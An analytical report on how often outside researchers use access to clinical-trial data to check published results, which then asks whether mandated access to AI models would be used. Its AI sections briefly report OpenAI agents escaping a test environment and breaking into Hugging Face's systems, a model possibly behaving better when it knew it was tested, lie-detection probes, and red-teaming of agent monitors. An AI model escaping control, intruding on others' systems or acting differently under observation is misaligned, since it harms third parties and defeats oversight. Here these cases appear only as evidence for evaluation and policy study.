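Researchers also disagree about whether a dispute reflects a difference of method or bias. Keller and colleagues present the dispute over Study 329 as a difference of method, while Wilshire's team thought the changes in PACE had biased its results. A dated plan is the best way to tell which it is. The PACE trialists published their final plan after the main results, but the UK's Health Research Authority confirmed that they had made the changes before analysing the data. GSK has never produced the plan that would support Keller's account.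 The PACE changes therefore look more like a defensible choice, although staff who know which therapy each patient is receiving can form an impression of the results before any formal analysis.

### How the reanalysts obtained the data

Of the four disputed cases, only the rosiglitazone reanalysis got its patient-level data through an ordinary platform request. A tribunal ordered the release of the PACE data, and Medtronic commissioned the work on rhBMP-2. The team that reanalysed Study 329 applied through GSK's access system like any other applicant, but it also relied on a study report that GSK had agreed to publish under a legal settlement, and it had to negotiate for the original forms.

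Four famous cases can't show how often each route works, because disputes that involve lawyers attract attention, while a reanalysis that corrects a minor trial may go unnoticed. The routes also partly overlap. Nissen and Wolski found many of their rosiglitazone trials in the online register of results that GSK had set up under its 2004 settlement over paroxetine.

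## What is access worth when few people use it to check results?

The disputes over Study 329, PACE, rhBMP-2 and rosiglitazone began because someone had a reason to re-examine a particular treatment. Few researchers look for such reasons, so voluntary checking will find few contradictions of published results even if many trials are wrong. Access could still be worth providing if it exposes invented data, if a regulator routinely uses it to check trials, or if it makes trialists more careful.

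### How many contradictions to expect

By the end of 2015, the platforms in the Duke count listed 3,255 trials, and five approved projects aimed to validate a result. If each project checked one trial and published its findings, and if those findings contradicted the original as often as published reanalyses do (35% of the time), we would expect about two contradictions (5 × 0.35) in nearly three years.

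This calculation does not use the number of wrong trials in the catalogue. That number would be about 33 if 1% of the conclusions were wrong and about 814 if 25% were. In either case, volunteers who checked five trials they already distrusted might find two contradictions, and could not find more than five.

The table varies the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Trials checked, with published results | Share contradicted | Contradictions expected |
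|---|---|---|---|
| Five projects, one trial each, all published | 5 | 35% | 1.8 |
| Only a third of the projects publish | 1.7 | 35% | 0.6 |
| Contradictions are much rarer | 5 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Each project checks three trials | 15 | 35% | 5.3 |
| The 50 secondary analyses of treatment effects also count as checks | 55 | 35% | 19 |
| The same 55 checks, but contradictions are rarer | 55 | 5% | 2.8 |

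The fifth row is generous, because most secondary analyses would not test the trial's main claim. The single contradiction published by 2016 is consistent with the first two rows.

Demand has grown since then, but not enough to make checks common. The three main platforms now approve roughly 300 requests a year. If 0.7% to 4.4% of these are for checks, as in the earlier counts, there are 2 to 13 checks a year. At the 35% rate, they would produce one to five contradictions a year if every check were published.

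Five checks also reveal very little about the rest of the catalogue. Even if volunteers chose their five trials at random, they would have a 77% chance of finding no contradictions if the error rate were 5%, and a 24% chance if it were 25%. If they checked 300 random trials, they could expect about 15 contradictions at the lower rate and 75 at the higher, so they could easily tell the two rates apart.

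An error rate of 25% has some precedent in trials in pregnancy and childbirth. According to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, one group screened 374 such trials in 18 reviews by Cochrane, a network that summarizes medical evidence, and judged 95 of them too untrustworthy to include. The group assessed the trials' trustworthiness but did not reanalyze them, and they differ from the company trials on the platforms.

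### Finding invented data

People who invent trial patients often take a spreadsheet with one row per patient, copy blocks of rows, and change a few numbers. A reader can see the copying in the spreadsheet but not in averages calculated from it.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked for such patterns in 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020 (Carlisle 2020, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*). For the 153 trials whose patient-level data he had, he coloured and sorted the cells to find repeated sequences, reran the statistical tests and compared the results with the manuscript.

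Carlisle counted data as false if they contained duplicated patients, impossible values, figures copied from other papers or wrong calculations, whether or not the authors knew. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its flaws would have led to a retraction after publication.

| Trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* | Number | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
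| Without patient-level data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All trials before March 2019 | 314 | 12 (4%) | 8 (3%) |
| All trials after March 2019 | 212 | 61 (29%) | 35 (17%) |

The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the effect of having the data, because the 153 trials were not a random sample. Until early 2019, Carlisle requested data only when something had made him suspicious, such as copied text or an author's earlier false data. He obtained 16 spreadsheets. The journal then began to request data for trials it had provisionally accepted and for every trial from the seven countries that submitted the most: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. These requests produced another 137 spreadsheets.

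The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison because they cover all submissions, not only the trials Carlisle chose to examine. The share found to have false data rose from 4% to 29% when the journal began to request spreadsheets routinely. Part of the rise could reflect a larger share of Chinese trials, but among Chinese trials alone the count rose from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49. Authors are unlikely to have begun inventing far more data that spring, so most of the increase probably came from having the spreadsheets.

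The exact rates are less certain. Carlisle judged the trials by himself, knew where they came from, and wrote that the paper "records my opinion". He also wondered whether he had been quicker to suspect trials from China and Egypt. *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020) called the 153 trials a "biased, select sample". The editorial nevertheless multiplied the rates for the seven countries by the number of trials registered there, and estimated that those countries alone might have produced 200,000 to 300,000 false trials. Some rates come from very few trials, including four from Iran and seven from Egypt, so the estimate could be far off.

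Suspicion was a poor guide to which trials needed checking. Carlisle found false data in 8 of the 16 trials he had picked because he doubted them, and in 59 (43%) of the 137 whose data the journal requested under its later policy. Volunteers who check only the trials they doubt would overlook many others with false data.

In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) looked for other warning signs in 209 trials from the last year of Carlisle's sample. They classed 35 as problematic, meaning that the journal would have had to retract them. Each of the 35 was run at a single hospital or centre, and they had slightly fewer authors than the rest, but the same was true of many sound trials. The journal had patient-level data for all 35, partly because an editor can rarely gather enough evidence to condemn a trial without it. Bramley and colleagues relied on the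 journal's original investigations, so they did not independently confirm Carlisle's judgements.

Some fraud can be detected without patient-level data. Carlisle had earlier shown that the published averages in one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have resulted from random assignment. The investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*. But that method works best on authors who have published many trials, and 61 of the 73 submissions with false data had unremarkable averages at the start of the trial.

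Spreadsheets don't reveal every problem either. Carlisle edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal published it in March 2019. He discovered that someone had copied whole segments of the data only when he later sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight. In another case, he noticed that three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with altered ages or weights, only when he opened the three files together. Ioannidis points out that a more skilful fabricator would have escaped detection.

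The reanalysts who found no contradictions in 26 trials did not look for invented patients, so their findings are consistent with Carlisle's. The trials they reanalysed had already passed review, whereas Carlisle saw whatever authors submitted. He and Bramley's team found the worst problems in single-centre hospital trials, which are not the kind that drug companies list on their platforms. The benefit therefore comes mainly from journals that demand data before publication, although rejected authors can submit to another journal. By the time Carlisle wrote, 24 of the trials with false data had been published, including 15 "zombies".

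### Ivermectin

The value of a check depends on how many patients the result affects, so a single check can matter a great deal. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people took ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, against the disease. In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar and five colleagues in Egypt posted a preprint, an article not yet peer-reviewed, about what they described as a trial with 600 patients. They reported that ivermectin greatly reduced deaths. About 30 other studies later cited the preprint.

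A revised version, posted that December, linked to a file of patient-level data. In July 2021, the student Jack Lawrence reported in *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* (Grftr News) that the file did not match the article. The article reported four deaths among patients with milder disease on standard treatment, but the file had none. Nick Brown, who specializes in detecting scientific fraud, found that someone had copied data between patients, including the misspelling "coguh". About half of the deaths appeared to be duplicates, and almost half of the patients who died had died before the trial's stated start. The preprint site withdrew the article a day after Lawrence contacted it.

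Brown and three other volunteers then examined 26 studies of ivermectin for COVID-19. The BBC's *Ivermectin* reported that five contained signs of faked data and five more had serious errors or other warning signs. The researchers who ran 14 of the studies did not send data. The volunteers treated this as a possible sign of fraud, but honest trialists often ignore requests for data too.

The suspect studies strongly influenced the overall result. *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) found that the risk of death was 92% lower with ivermectin in the potentially fraudulent study. In the studies with a low risk of bias, it was only 4% lower, which could easily be due to chance. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, which combined 40 trials, found no significant effect on deaths.

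The preprint had linked to the data for more than six months before anyone reported a problem, so availability alone was not enough to expose the problem. But Lawrence did not have to write an analysis plan or wait for a company's approval, as he would have on a controlled-access platform.

### When checking is somebody's job

A regulator can check trials whether or not outsiders are interested in them. *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents* (Turner, 2005) explains that the FDA's reviewers repeat the company's analyses and check the original protocol to see whether the company changed its hypothesis after seeing the results. A company that wants approval must report all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials of the drug, so it cannot withhold those with unfavorable results.

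The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, and several teams have compared these with the journal articles on the same trials. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) compares the two for new drugs approved in 2001 and 2002. The conclusion differed in 9 of 99 cases, and in all nine the article was more favourable to the drug. The articles also left out 41 of the 179 main outcomes in the FDA's files, according to the corrected figures in *Correction* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2009).

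*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared four newer antidepressants with twelve older ones. The table's detailed counts for the older drugs come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, and those for heart devices come from *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*.

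| Products and approval dates | Trials not published | Published conclusions that differed from the FDA's |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 2001 to 2002 | 36 of 164 | 9 of 99 (9%) |
| Older antidepressants, 1987 to 2002 | 23 of 74 | 11 of 51 (22%) |
| Newer antidepressants, 2008 to 2013 | 6 of 30 | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| High-risk heart devices, 2005 to 2020 | 37 of 165 | 8 of 128 (6%) |

These comparisons cover every trial that met each team's criteria, so they avoid the main weakness of volunteer reanalyses. But they mostly measure selective reporting rather than calculation errors. In 120 of the device trials, the article and the FDA's documents named the same main outcome, and their results for it always agreed to within 5%.

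For example, the FDA judged two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine negative. The company's article pooled them, used a different method than planned to account for patients who dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. It didn't give the separate results until the fifth page of its results section. Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the same two trials and found no significant effect. Readers could have discovered this from the FDA's published review without seeing any patient's record.

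Sometimes the numbers themselves differ between FDA reports and journal papers. *Agreements and Discrepancies between FDA Reports and Journal Papers on Biologic Agents* compared how many rheumatoid arthritis patients responded to treatment according to each. The figures differed in 24 of 61 comparisons, 11 of them significantly. The journal figure was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so a discrepancy doesn't always mean that the company exaggerated.

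The FDA can also be wrong. Its statistical and clinical reviewers disagreed about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, based on the same two trials. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* argues that the statistical review contained several mistaken inferences and that the clinical review was too dismissive of the trial with the less favourable result. Researchers who count differences between an article and the FDA's reading as errors in the article will sometimes be wrong, because the error is the FDA's.

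Companies usually send the European Medicines Agency (EMA) summaries or PDF listings, which are hard to analyse, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. In September 2022, the agency began a pilot in which companies can choose to submit structured files. The pilot had included ten applications by June 2025, according to EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025).

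EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications. In a survey, 83% of participants saw some added value, for example because reviewers could answer questions themselves instead of asking the company. The survey cannot show how often the analyses changed a decision. According to the report, European regulators also need more statistical programmers and biostatisticians. A proposed EU law would require companies to submit such data systematically, and EMA expects it to take effect in 2028 at the earliest.

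### Does the prospect of a check make trialists more careful?

If access to trial data deterred every error, reanalyses would not contradict the published results, and people might stop requesting the data. Requests could be about as rare if access deterred nobody and nobody bothered to check. Evidence of deterrence therefore has to come from what trialists do before an outsider sees the data.

*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that between June 2023 and February 2024, the journal *Anaesthesia* asked teams with trials under review for their patient-level data and code. Of the 68 teams in the analysis, 59 (87%) sent data, a far higher share than usually do when another researcher asks after publication. Six teams (9%) replied that they had found errors in their own manuscripts, which nobody at the journal had pointed out, and wanted to correct them. Another team withdrew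 its paper without sending any data.

The request seems to have prompted some authors to look again, but there was no comparison group, and some of them might have found the errors anyway. Bramley also did not check the data. Applying Carlisle's methods to these newer spreadsheets, and comparing trials from the same countries, would show whether false data had become rarer since the journal changed its policy. A fall could also mean that dishonest authors had learned to submit elsewhere.

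The antidepressant trials suggest that public exposure can change behaviour. Of the trials that the FDA did not judge positive, companies published 11% in agreement with the FDA for the older drugs and 47% for the newer ones. The FDA reviewed both groups, so its scrutiny alone had not prevented selective publication. Between the two periods, US law began to require companies to register trials and post summary results. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough to cause the change. Either way, the change is not evidence about access to patient-level data.

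The clearest reported change among sponsors is in how they prepare to share data. Ross said in 2024 that Johnson & Johnson now runs all its trials intending to share the data. This should make the files cheaper to prepare and easier to use, but it doesn't show that the trials contain fewer mistakes.

Deterrence also depends on how likely a check seems. In the Duke count, about one in 650 listed trials was the subject of a project meant to validate it, which is too few to worry many trialists. But researchers had requested 15.5% of the trials for some purpose, and any of these researchers might find an error by chance, as the lung-disease team did when it discovered its swapped groups during another analysis. *Anaesthesia* requested data for about two thirds of trials after March 2019, so authors who knew of the policy had much more reason to be careful.

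### Costs and feared harms

Access would be very expensive if checking were its only purpose. The National Cancer Institute could add a study to its system for about $17,000. At that price, preparing all 3,255 trials in the Duke count would have cost about $55 million, or nearly $30 million for each of the two expected contradictions. The cost for company trials may be very different, because many are small and some companies prepare data only after approving a request. Most of the spending also supports new research, so charging it all to checking would be unfair. Ross still lists paying for sharing sustainably among the unsolved problems.

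Checking before publication takes much less effort because the authors have just finished working with the file. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet. That is roughly 460 hours for 153 trials, or 11 to 12 hours for each of the 40 "zombies" he found. These figures exclude the authors' time and the many hours the journal's editors spent trying, often in vain, to get universities and regulators to investigate.

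Opponents of sharing feared that outsiders would identify patients, raise false alarms about safety or use the data for commercial gain and lawsuits. Ross reported in April 2024 that none of this had happened at YODA, which had by then approved 368 requests. The project's leaders have an interest in reporting no problems, but Ross's account fits the little other evidence there is. EMA reported no data protection incidents in the first five applications of its pilot.

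Such harms could still happen at a low rate. If 1% of approved projects led to a privacy breach, the chance of seeing none in 368 would be about 2.5%, so the record is compatible with any rate up to about 1%. False safety alarms are better counted against the 119 papers that YODA's users had published, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Some breaches may also go unnoticed, and people can disagree about whether an alarm was false. Reanalysts do publish mistakes, such as the missed deaths in the rosiglitazone reanalysis.

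YODA has had no known breaches, but its access controls may be the reason, so its record is weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could download the same files.

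## Would outside researchers use mandated access to AI models?

At the end of 2026, no US state gives independent researchers a right to study an AI company's models, so nobody can count how many would use one. The closest evidence comes from the European Union, where researchers have been able to request internal data from large online platforms since October 2025. They filed 49 applications in nearly seven months, far fewer than they had said they would.

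Many people or almost none may use a right to access AI models, depending on the kind of access it gives. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot and record the answers. Deeper access might include the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), its hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between question and answer) or its training records.

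### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. They must also send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Their public reports must disclose the involvement of outside evaluators "(if any)", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The final law omits an earlier draft's requirement for annual audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the delay until 2030 would have given a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

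New York's RAISE Act also originally required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law dropped the audit, and developers only have to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Annual independent audits begin a year later, with rules on the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits cover the developer's compliance with the law, so an auditor may spend more time on documents than on the model.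 Other researchers will be able to read the auditor's report but will not get access to the model.

The code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which developers can choose to sign, includes requirements on external access. To match these requirements, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels of access for evaluators, defined by how much of the model they can reach, what they learn about it and how long they have. The levels are meant for evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, a much smaller group than everyone who might want to study a model.

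A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, does give independent researchers the right to request data from the largest online services, under Article 40. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under this act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that this brings OpenAI under Article 40. OpenAI must comply from January 2027.

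| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Enacted | Nobody outside the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, without its audit requirement | Nobody outside the developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in January 2028 | Independent auditors |
| Code of practice under the EU AI Act | Applies to developers that sign | External evaluators of dangerous capabilities |
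| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | In use for platforms; covers ChatGPT from January 2027 | Independent researchers who apply |
| US federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Auditors |

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body to test models before release. The Act is unlikely to become law soon. The White House prefers the industry to police itself, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), and few people expect quick action from Washington.

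For now, most deep access in the United States depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies with the same access as an employee. These "embedded" evaluators would be selected for a task, like the teams that Medtronic let YODA recruit, whereas researchers who apply to Vivli bring their own questions.

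### Planned and actual requests under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. Article 40(12) lets them ask a platform for data that are publicly accessible, and the platform runs the application process. Article 40(4) lets them request data that are not public. A national regulator vets these applications and, if it approves one, tells the platform what to hand over. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children, or the platform's measures against them.

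Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible for most of these platforms, surveyed researchers between March and May 2025, before the second route opened. *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports 116 responses, 103 of them from researchers who planned to apply within a year. These 103 expected to make 602 applications, nearly six each, because every platform requires a separate one. They planned to submit 448 of them in the first six months.

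The route opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications in total, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is 11% of the number that the 103 survey respondents alone had planned to submit over a slightly shorter period.

Coimisiún na Meán had called its figures indicative, and had asked researchers to pass the survey on to each other, which tends to reach the most interested people. Researchers can also tell a regulator that they will apply to six platforms without having to follow through. But a shortfall this large is a good reason to distrust surveys in which AI researchers say how much they would use a new right of access.

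The 49 applications amount to about seven a month. The three trial platforms in the Duke count received proposals at about the same rate in their first three years. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the platforms hold very different things, but in both cases a new and much-discussed right of access drew few requests at first.

Nobody seems to have received much data yet. In May, a Commission official said that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute that advises applicants, told a conference that regulators had still approved no Article 40(4) applications, according to notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Twelve days earlier, however, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch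 was "already using" this kind of access to study Google's AI summaries. They may have meant that AlgorithmWatch had applied. Even if AlgorithmWatch did have access, almost every applicant was still waiting or had been turned down.

The low number is therefore weak evidence of how many people want the data, because researchers had good reason to wait until somebody succeeded. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) describes 27 test requests made across all the EU's member states in 2024, before the procedure existed, none of which yielded meaningful data. The older route for public data has a mixed record. Of the 27 researchers in the Irish survey who had used a platform's existing access programme, two had received everything they asked for, 16 had received part of it and nine had received nothing. A researcher's chances evidently depend a great deal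 on which company receives the request. The media researcher Axel Bruns reports on his blog, Snurblog, that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

### Who needs more than ordinary queries?

A researcher can test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Polish than in English by asking it a few thousand questions in each language. A right of access would add little for this researcher, except perhaps free use or protection from losing the account. Trial data can't be studied this way, because nobody outside the company can learn anything about an individual patient without permission.

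Other questions require looking inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested which ones do. For each of three kinds of audit, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. They varied the probe's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see, and measured how well it did on new cases.

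| What the auditor wants to know | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How far do a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially the early ones |
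| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four large language models | The first step into the hidden layers |

A researcher who studies discrimination would thus gain more from a bigger computing budget than from access to the model's internals, but one who suspects the developer of doctoring the evidence would need that access. For detecting lies, access beyond the first hidden layer helped little, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the probe's training data. Goyal and colleagues trained the small classifiers themselves, so the first two results may not carry over to commercial chatbots. They also point out that a better probe might achieve more with the same access.

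The study shows how researchers can work without a developer's permission. Its lie detection test used models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, whose developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download the models and read their hidden layers. Published weights can therefore replace mandated access for general questions about how language models work, but not for questions about how a particular closed model behaves or why it did something on a particular occasion.

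The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what access outside researchers lack. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation was carried out by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report.

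Evaluators say they want more than this. In a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organizations that assess AI systems, asks for the same access to systems, data and tools as a company's own assessors have. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatures are evidence that prominent people support deep access, but they don't show how many signatories would spend months inside a company using it. Given the Irish survey, we shouldn't assume that most would.

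Applicants under the Digital Services Act seem to want data about both platforms and their users. In the Irish survey, 55% expected to request data about a platform's systems or how it governs them, and 57% wanted anonymous records of individual users. For receiving the data, 67% chose a programming interface and only 33% chose a secure environment run by the platform, where the most sensitive material would probably have to stay.

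### Effort, skills and careers

Applying for deep access takes at least as much work as applying for trial data. One team requested TikTok data under Article 40(4) on the day the portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The team got its answer about 80 working days later, on 19 February 2026. Its application had failed on five of seven points, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team had not proved that it was independent of commercial interests or that it could keep the data secure.

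According to Bruns's notes, regulators expect applicants to have a data management plan, an assessment of privacy risks, and security that meets international standards. Applicants must also describe data they have never seen, because platforms' published catalogues are "underdeveloped and highly superficial". Trial researchers often can't see the list of variables either, but they can read the protocol and guess what the staff measured.

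Embedded evaluators also have to negotiate a contract. Anthropic's chief executive said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets. The measures under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A university researcher who needs to publish might well decline these terms.

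A shortage of qualified people may limit outside research more for AI models than for clinical trials. Many medical statisticians, and even some students, can analyse a trial, but few people outside the leading AI companies can examine the inside of their models. Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit, and that one Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. A ban on working at two companies at once would stretch this group further. If five developers each wanted four embedded evaluators, they would need 20 people instead of sharing a team of four.

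In the Irish survey, which was about platform data and not AI, only 28% of respondents, or about 32 people, worked in computing or data science, compared with 43% in the social sciences. Social scientists can do good research on what a chatbot tells its users, but most would need a partner from computing to study its hidden layers.

Researchers probably have a stronger career incentive to test AI models than to reanalyse trials. Nobody outside the developer knows how a newly released model will behave, so almost any careful test produces something new to publish. The exception is repeating the developer's own evaluation to check the published score. This is the closest equivalent to reproducing a trial's results, and a matching score is probably as hard to publish as a confirmed trial result.

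Paid evaluators don't necessarily do this kind of checking either. Booz Allen and other firms evaluate AI systems for clients, but Curi notes that some evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models. Booz Allen's head of AI complained that evaluators lean towards a "performance-only view of the world".

Some researchers also worry about retaliation. In the Irish survey, 43% feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms, and in its letter the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliation by the companies. A lawsuit could harm a researcher far more than offending a trialist would. Legal protection might therefore increase demand for access at little expense. But it would not address lack of funding, the obstacle survey respondents named most often (58%). Only 16% had full funding for their planned work.

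### Is the trial record too low or too high a guide?

Low interest in checking trials could be a poor guide to how much interest there would be in studying AI models. Trials on data-sharing platforms are finished, and doctors may have moved on to other drugs, whereas chatbots are in use now. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function alone. Chatbots' behaviour interests lawyers, teachers, journalists and psychologists as well as the specialists who would read a trial report. The SPRINT contest also suggests that analysts are drawn to famous trials, and the leading AI models are more famous than any trial.

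Audit laws also create demand for access. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual audit of every large developer. Because these audits are mandatory, how often researchers choose to use clinical trial data has no bearing on this demand. The better comparison is with the drug regulators who repeat companies' analyses as part of their job.

On the other hand, researchers who want trial data have few alternatives to the platforms, while those who study AI can query the public product or download a model with published weights. These substitutes will satisfy many of those who now say they want access. Delays also matter more for AI, because a developer may replace a model within months, whereas trial data can stay useful for decades. If deep access to AI models took eight months or more, as access to trial data often does, many applicants would receive a model that few people still used.

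These arguments apply to different kinds of access. Demand for ordinary queries is almost certainly higher than the use of clinical trial data would suggest, but most of it is already met without a mandate. For weights, hidden layers and training records, the use of trial data looks like a reasonable guide to demand and may even overstate it, because the work takes similar effort and fewer people have the skills.

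At the rate seen up to May 2026, European regulators would receive about 88 Article 40(4) applications a year, or three to four for each of the roughly 25 services then covered. If ChatGPT attracted ten times the average, a rough estimate for OpenAI would be 35 applications a year, somewhat fewer than the YODA Project receives. Applications could rise quickly once regulators approve the first requests, as they did at Vivli after a slow start, or stay low if regulators keep rejecting them.

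ChatGPT's inclusion under Article 40 will be the first real, though limited, test of whether outside researchers use mandated access to AI models. Article 40 now covers 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and it is not settled whether ordinary conversations count as a related system. Coimisiún na Meán's examples of internal data include tests of new features and records of content moderation, but not model weights. If a researcher requests weights or training records in 2027, the outcome will show whether the law covers them.

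Article 40(4) also covers research into whether a company's safety measures are adequate, which is close to checking the company's own claims. If regulators published the purpose of each application, as the trial platforms do, anyone could see whether such checks are as rare for AI as they have been for medicines.

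## What does the trial record imply about the value of mandated access to AI models?

The number of applicants is a poor measure of the value of access, because one commissioned team may find a fault that affects millions of users, while hundreds of applicants may never test a developer's claims. The trial record gives good reason to assign people to check those claims, and little reason to expect many checks from a law that only lets researchers apply. We can't infer from it how often a check would find something wrong with an AI safety claim. The only direct evidence on that comes from a few cases in which outsiders examined a developer's own assessment.

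### What outside evaluators have found

METR, the non-profit that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. These reviews are the closest AI equivalent to a published reanalysis, because METR examined Anthropic's conclusions and some of the unpublished evidence behind them.

METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that nobody had asked it to take. METR agreed the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and it suspected the model might have behaved better when it recognized it was being tested. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

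METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the most reassuring answer staff could choose was that the chance was below 50%, so even a unanimous survey could not have shown that it was very low.

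Five of the 16 participants first gave less reassuring answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) found the evidence in the report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the model's public record supported that conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result.

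METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and also agreed with its main conclusion. All three reviews therefore agreed with the main conclusion, a result similar to that of the trial reanalyses, which contradicted none of 26 conclusions. But with only three cases, the same calculation used for the trials shows that the true rate of contradiction could be as high as 71%. All three reviews also concern a single company, which had agreed to them.

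Evaluators have added more when they looked for weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR researcher spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

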